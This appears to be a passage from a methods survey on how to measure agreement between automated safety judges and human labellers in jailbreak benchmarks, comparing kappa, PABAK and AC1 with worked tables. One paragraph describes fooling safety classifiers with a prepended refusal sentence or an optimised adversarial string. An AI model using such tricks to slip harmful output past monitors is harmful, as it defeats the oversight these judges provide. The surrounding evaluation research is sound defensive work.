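Weighting magnifies human mistakes. If a labeller wrongly calls one of the 300 drawn refusals a compliance, the estimated number of compliances rises by 32. A second person should therefore check every drawn output that the first labeller calls a compliance.

Labellers may also miss real compliances. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a well-documented tendency to answer "negative" more often when positives are rare, and warns that people working under the same conditions may make the same errors. Mixing the flagged replies with the random draw helps, since labellers then see compliances regularly. They also shouldn't see the judges' labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this makes people more likely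 to agree with it.

Known examples can test the labellers, but they need to cover the rare category. Gao added harmless text around harmful content, then had two people check 80 replies that a judge had wrongly cleared as a result. They agreed on 75, and Gao left out kappa because almost every reply was harmful. To show that the two were competent, Gao reports that they recognised 12 of 12 and 11 of 12 known harmful examples. But someone who called everything harmful would also have scored 12 of 12, so the test also needed examples of harmless replies, the rare category here.

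Annotators can reasonably apply different standards to the same reply. Wan and colleagues' annotator, for example, required fake news to be plausible enough to cause harm, but accepted hacking instructions even if they wouldn't work. The team treats its labels as one explicit reference, not as the truth. Yang and colleagues keep a third label, "disputed", for replies that could reasonably be labeled either way. An author could calculate sensitivity and specificity twice, counting the disputed replies first as refusals and then as compliances, to show how much the results depend on them.

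### Whether accuracy carries over

The most serious difficulty is that a judge's accuracy can change with the target model and the attack. Wan and colleagues' figures are detailed enough to separate the HarmBench classifier's results for their two models:

| Target model | Compliances caught | False alarms | Rate reported by the classifier | Rate from human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17 of 22 | 6 of 498 | 4.4% | 4.2% |
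| Llama-3-8B | 10 of 26 | 0 of 494 | 1.9% | 5.0% |

The classifier's sensitivity is 77% on one model but 38% on Llama-3, mostly because it missed 14 of Llama-3's replies to requests for misinformation. Different definitions of harm may explain some of these misses. The team also gave the classifier only the first 1,500 characters of each reply.

Correcting both rates with the classifier's overall sensitivity and specificity makes the comparison worse. The corrected rates are 6.9% for Llama-2 and 2.4% for Llama-3. This widens the gap from 2.5 points to 4.5, even though Llama-3's rate is slightly higher according to the human labels. Using Gao's figures from the HarmBench validation set would be even worse. They imply a false-alarm rate of 16%, but the classifier flagged only 3.2% of outputs across both models, so the corrected rate would be about −16%.

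In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same kind of failure with judges that marked exam answers. With one shared calibration, the correction confidently ranked two models in the wrong order. Fiedler recommends estimating sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately for each target model and not sharing a calibration if the values clearly differ. This value is also the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, so any mismatch between models has a larger effect when the value is small.

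New attacks can also change a judge's accuracy. When Gao put a one-sentence refusal before harmful replies that the general-purpose judges had correctly flagged, the judges changed their labels on 39% to 88% of the replies. The HarmBench classifier changed its label on only 0.4%, but an attack that used its weights to search for a misleading string of characters succeeded on 21 of 30 replies. Testing on earlier validation samples would not have revealed either weakness.

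Authors can label part of each new run instead of relying on a judge's accuracy from another study. Labelling the 600 replies in the sampling example would cost about $1,100 at the price per reply that Souly and colleagues paid for five readers.

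## Where the four views disagree, and what would decide between them

Proponents of all four views calculate the same kappa, PABAK and AC1 from the same four counts. They disagree about what readers of a refusal benchmark need to know, and about some facts that researchers could check but mostly haven't.

### Does reliability belong to the judges or to the sample?

Krippendorff and Vach think that a reliability figure describes how judges perform on particular data, so it should change when the target model changes. Researchers who validate a judge once and then run it on many models assume that some property of the judge stays the same across those models.

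The jailbreak study *ATTCK-R* (2026) makes a good test case because it gives the full table for its judge. On 279 replies, the judge and the human annotators agreed on 142 refusals and 104 compliances. The judge also raised 15 false alarms and missed 18 compliances, so it wrongly flagged 9.6% of refusals and missed 14.8% of compliances. Here is how the same judge would do on other target models if those two error rates stayed fixed:

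| True share of compliances | Rate the judge would report | Kappa with human labels | AC1 with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.4% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 10.3% | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.02 | 0.89 |

The reported rate is nearly right in the top row and almost 100 times too high in the bottom one. A kappa of 0.76 from a balanced validation sample therefore doesn't show that the reported rate for a safe model is accurate. Kappa at least falls as the reported rate becomes less accurate, while AC1 rises.

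The factual part of the dispute is whether sensitivity and specificity carry over to new target models, as the table assumes. The evidence so far is mostly against this. In Wan and colleagues' run, the HarmBench classifier was about twice as sensitive on one Llama model as on the other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that judges' accuracy varied with the target model, the attack and the subject of the request, although only among replies that one judge had already flagged.

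Researchers could settle the matter by having several target models answer the same requests, having people label the replies under one rubric, and comparing each judge's sensitivity and specificity across models. With 100 compliances from each model, a sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about six points. If sensitivity and specificity held steady across models, authors could publish them once and calculate the kappa to expect at any prevalence. If they varied, which looks more likely, they would also depend on the sample, which would support what kappa's defenders say about reliability but weaken their critics' case.

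### What does "chance" mean when a judge repeats itself?

AC1 assumes that judges guess on some items, and PABAK treats chance agreement as a coin toss. Neither assumption seems to fit a language model run at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next word. Such a judge should give a particular output the same label every time, so perhaps it never agrees with anyone by luck.

A judge model doesn't always give the same verdict on identical inputs, even at temperature 0. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts ten times under those conditions. Its verdict was the same all ten times for 40 of the prompts. On the other ten, pairs of runs disagreed about 32% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the three possible verdicts would have produced disagreement about 67% of the time. A typical prompt in this group must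 have split roughly eight verdicts to two, which suggests that the judge favored one verdict on these prompts rather than choosing at random.

Other studies of repeated runs differ widely. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that verdicts flipped 13.6% of the time on average, and more than 20% of the time on 28% of questions. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports Krippendorff's alpha between 0.93 and 0.99 for repeated runs of a dozen judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports alpha between 0.27 and 0.56 for three other judges on the same benchmark, and the best of them gave the same judgment on all three runs in 61.3% of cases. Because results vary this much, authors need to measure repeatability for their own judge and settings.

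These judges were mostly assessing the quality of answers, which is probably harder than recognising a plain refusal. But even slight inconsistency matters when compliances are rare. Suppose a judge always catches the one compliance among 150 replies, but has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each of the 149 refusals, independently on each run. It would raise no false alarms on about 22% of runs, and one or two on most of the others. Although the judge is unchanged, the kappa between two runs would be 1 if neither has a false alarm, 0.66 if one has a single false alarm and the other has none, and 0.49 if each has one, on different replies.

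A perfectly repeatable judge still needs Cohen's correction for chance, because a program that always prints "refusal" is perfectly repeatable too. Repeatability also doesn't show that a judge responds to the right things. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.98 across repeated runs on another benchmark, JudgeBench, but its verdict changed on 37% of items when the two answers were swapped.

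None of the chance terms deals with mistakes that judges share. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth, with r as the correlation, is

n / [1 + (n − 1) × r] = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if they ignored shared errors. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find such errors.

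The choice of chance term also determines what authors should report when both judges give every item the same label. In *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, Xu (2026) and a language model each checked 20 prompts for nine rhetorical features. Both found two of the features in all 20 prompts, and Xu reports a kappa of 1.000 for each of those two. PABAK and AC1 would both equal 1 here, but Cohen's kappa is undefined because its formula gives 0/0. Leaving out those two features lowers the median kappa from 0.71 to 0.67.

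Running each judge ten times on the same replies, including the plain refusals, could settle part of this dispute. Researchers could then compare how often each judge disagrees with itself and with the other judges. If two judges disagree no more often than one judge does with itself, the disagreement is probably noise, and a majority vote over several runs should remove much of it. If they disagree far more often, they are probably applying different standards. The same runs would test AC1's estimate of how often the judges guessed. For the table (147, 1, 1, 1), that estimate is 5.3% of replies, or about eight, and the runs would show how many replies get different labels from run to run.

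### Agreement on the rare label, or a stable rate?

Supporters of PABAK and AC1 can argue that most readers want only a stable attack success rate. Supporters of category figures can reply that when compliances are rare, readers need to know whether the judges label the same outputs as compliances.

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for both sides in *ASCII Attack*. They compared two wordings of the same harmful requests on eleven target models and had five judges label every reply. On replies to the main wording, the attack success rate ranged from 11% to 62% depending on the judge. Kappa for the ten pairs of judges ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, with a mean of 0.24. All five judges labelled the same reply compliance only 1.4% of the time, and at least one dissented on 62.9% of replies.

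Yet all five judges gave a higher attack success rate for the main wording than for the plain one, by between 8 and 20 percentage points. The panel is therefore consistent on which wording works better, despite its poor agreement. Its ratings don't establish how often the wording works, or which topics are most exposed, because the judges rank the topics differently.

Some of the low kappas reflect differences in the judges' strictness more than confusion about which replies are harmful. JailbreakBench's judge flagged 62% of these replies and Llama Guard 4 flagged 11%. Even if JailbreakBench's judge had flagged every reply that Llama Guard 4 did, kappa at those rates would be only 0.14. Two judges could therefore rank all the replies in the same order of harmfulness and still have a kappa that Landis and Koch would call "slight".

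When judges outside the panel are included, even the direction of the difference between the two wordings depends on the judge. On the eight target models that they scored in full, HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's grader both gave the main wording a lower attack success rate than the plain one, by 33.7 points in StrongREJECT's case. Gu and colleagues attribute most of StrongREJECT's reversal to how they had worded the plain requests. These were analytical questions, so a textbook answer counted as a success. When they regraded about 1,500 replies against more operational versions of the questions, the gap shrank from 34 points to 10. The explanation is convincing but partial, and an author who had used only one of the three benchmarks' judges would not have known that another could reverse the result.

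High agreement between the judge and people doesn't guarantee a reliable comparison either. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated significance tests on uncorrected judge scores. With many agreement measures for numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". With kappa on yes-or-no labels, the risk fell as agreement rose but didn't disappear.

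A comparison between two target models can be wrong when the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose both models comply 1% of the time and the judge catches 90% of the compliances from each, but it wrongly flags 2% of the first model's refusals and 0.5% of the second's. The judge labels about 98% and 99% of their replies correctly, but the measured attack success rates are 2.9% and 1.4%. The first model therefore appears to comply about twice as often as the second, although their true rates are the same.

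What readers need depends on the claim, so more data can't settle it. An author who claims that one attack beats another should show the comparison under each judge. An author who then studies the harmful replies needs agreement on which replies are harmful. When the rate is close to zero, both should read the flagged replies, because there are so few. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, a fifth of the prompts got inconsistent verdicts, but the same model won all ten runs because the changes mostly cancelled out over 50 prompts. When only one reply in 150 is flagged, a change to that verdict has nothing to offset it.

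### Can pooling restore the balance?

If judges label nearly every reply a refusal, an author could add replies from a weaker target model, or from a stronger attack, until about half are compliances. Kappa would then be defined and much steadier. Kraemer's model seems to support this, since judges can't show that they can tell replies apart unless the replies differ.

The trouble, as when an author pools several yes-or-no criteria, is that the groups may differ while the judges tell nothing apart within them. Take 1,000 replies from a safe model, of which one judge flags 6% and the other flags 5%, with no relation between their choices. By chance, they share 1,000 × 0.06 × 0.05 = 3 flags. Then add 1,000 replies from an unsafe model, all of which both judges flag:

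| Replies | Table (a, b, c, d) | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model | (893, 47, 57, 3) | 89.60% | 89.60% | 0 |
| Unsafe model | (0, 0, 0, 1000) | 100% | 100% | undefined |
| Pooled | (893, 47, 57, 1003) | 94.80% | 50.15% | 0.90 |

The pooled kappa is "almost perfect", although neither group provides evidence that the judges can recognise a compliance. The pooled kappa measures only the difference between the groups. Two programs that checked which model wrote each reply, and flagged the safe model's replies at random, would get an equally high kappa.

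Xu's study has a real table much like this one. It covers 1,800 replies from 36 combinations of language, prompting method and target model. Half of the combinations use plain or translated requests, and the other half use prompts found by an automated optimiser. At each of three cutoffs, the main judge, GPT-4o, labelled at most 6.3% of replies to the plain or translated requests as compliance, and at least 99.9% of replies to the optimised prompts.

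To check these labels, Xu had a second judge, Qwen-Max, score 303 of the replies, and found a kappa of 0.86. Xu considers that kappa well behaved because each judge labelled about half of the replies as compliance, but that balance comes from how Xu chose the replies. The sampling plan took six replies from each combination, 216 in total, and one dropped out because Qwen-Max returned nothing. Xu then added 88 that both judges had scored in an earlier, partial pass. The final set has 151 replies from the plain half and 152 from the optimised half.

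Xu gives each judge's attack success rate in both halves and the overall agreement, which is enough to reconstruct the tables, with GPT-4o as the first judge:

| Replies | Table (a, b, c, d) | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain or translated | (145, 1, 3, 2) | 97.4% | 0.49 |
| Optimised | (0, 0, 17, 135) | 88.8% | 0 |
| Pooled | (145, 1, 20, 137) | 93.1% | 0.86 |

The kappa of 0.49 depends on six replies, and the kappa of 0 arises because GPT-4o used only one label. Shuffling Qwen-Max's labels within each half would remove any relation between the judges there but still leave a pooled kappa of about 0.84, so nearly all of the 0.86 comes from the contrast between the halves. That contrast is Xu's main finding, and it holds under both judges. The pooled kappa adds little evidence that the judges would label the same replies as compliances within either half.

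The scoring also builds in some agreement, because Xu adds the same keyword bonus to both judges' ratings before applying the cutoff. Without the bonus, GPT-4o flags about 5% of the replies and Qwen-Max about 45%, they agree on 59.7%, and kappa is 0.11. Xu calls this a kappa paradox, but the paradox requires high agreement, and 59.7% isn't high. Kappa can't be much above 0.12 at those flag rates, and 0.11 is close to that limit, so Qwen-Max must have flagged nearly everything that GPT-4o did, along with about 120 other replies. The two judges differ greatly in strictness, and the shared bonus hides most of the difference.

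Shuffling labels within groups is an easy test for any pooled kappa. If the real value barely exceeds the shuffled one, the author should report kappa separately for each group. Adding compliances to the sample that humans label avoids part of the problem, because the proportion of compliances doesn't affect sensitivity or specificity. The source of the added compliances still matters, since those from a weak model may be easier to spot than those from a safe model.

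### An experiment to compare the statistics

The most useful experiment would test which statistic best predicts the error in a reported attack success rate. It would use the same judges and rubric in every run and vary the share of replies that comply, using 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. People would supply the reference labels without seeing the judges' labels. For each run, researchers would calculate kappa, PABAK, AC1 and agreement on compliance, both between pairs of automated judges and between each judge and the human labels.

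Researchers trying to decide between the four views shouldn't calculate the agreement statistics and the error from the same labels. If the automated judge is the first rater and the humans are the second, the error in the judge's attack success rate is exactly (c − b)/N, so anyone with human labels for the whole run can already calculate it. Researchers should instead test whether statistics from a validation sample predict the error on a new target model, and whether agreement between two automated judges can warn of an error when no human has labelled the new run.

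The runs should also come from different target models and attacks. It would be easier to mix compliances and refusals from a single labelled collection in different proportions, but each judge's sensitivity and specificity would then stay the same apart from sampling noise. Kappa would usually fall and AC1 rise as compliances became rare, which we already know from the formulas. Using both real runs and artificial mixes would be better still, because any difference between them would show how much the judges' accuracy changes with the target model.

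Cost is the main obstacle. At 0.1% compliance, a run needs 100,000 replies to contain 100 compliances, and labelling every reply at the price Souly and colleagues paid for five readers would cost about $184,000. People would instead have to label the flagged replies and a random sample of the rest, which would leave some uncertainty about missed compliances at the lowest compliance rates.

If kappa between automated judges dropped mainly on the runs where the reported rates were wrong, authors would have a good reason to keep it. To be worth reporting, AC1 or PABAK would need to predict the errors better than the number of disagreements, which seems unlikely given how closely both follow that number. If sensitivity and specificity from the validation sample predicted the errors on new target models, authors could validate a judge once and correct its rates afterwards. Otherwise, they would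 have to label part of every run.

None of these coefficients can predict the direction of an error, because they don't show which judge flags more. They may not predict its size either, since two judges in Wan and colleagues' run had the same kappa but only one got the attack success rate right.

No published study appears to do all of this. Arawjo's simulations are closest in purpose because they test whether agreement measures warn of false findings, but the outcome they measure is a mistaken significance test, not the error in an attack success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers enough target models and attacks, but its filtered sample can't show how many compliances StrongREJECT's judge missed. Wan and colleagues labelled every reply, but they used a single annotator and only two target models, both with compliance rates near 5%. A practical first step would be to extend their design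 to a model that almost never complies and one that often does.
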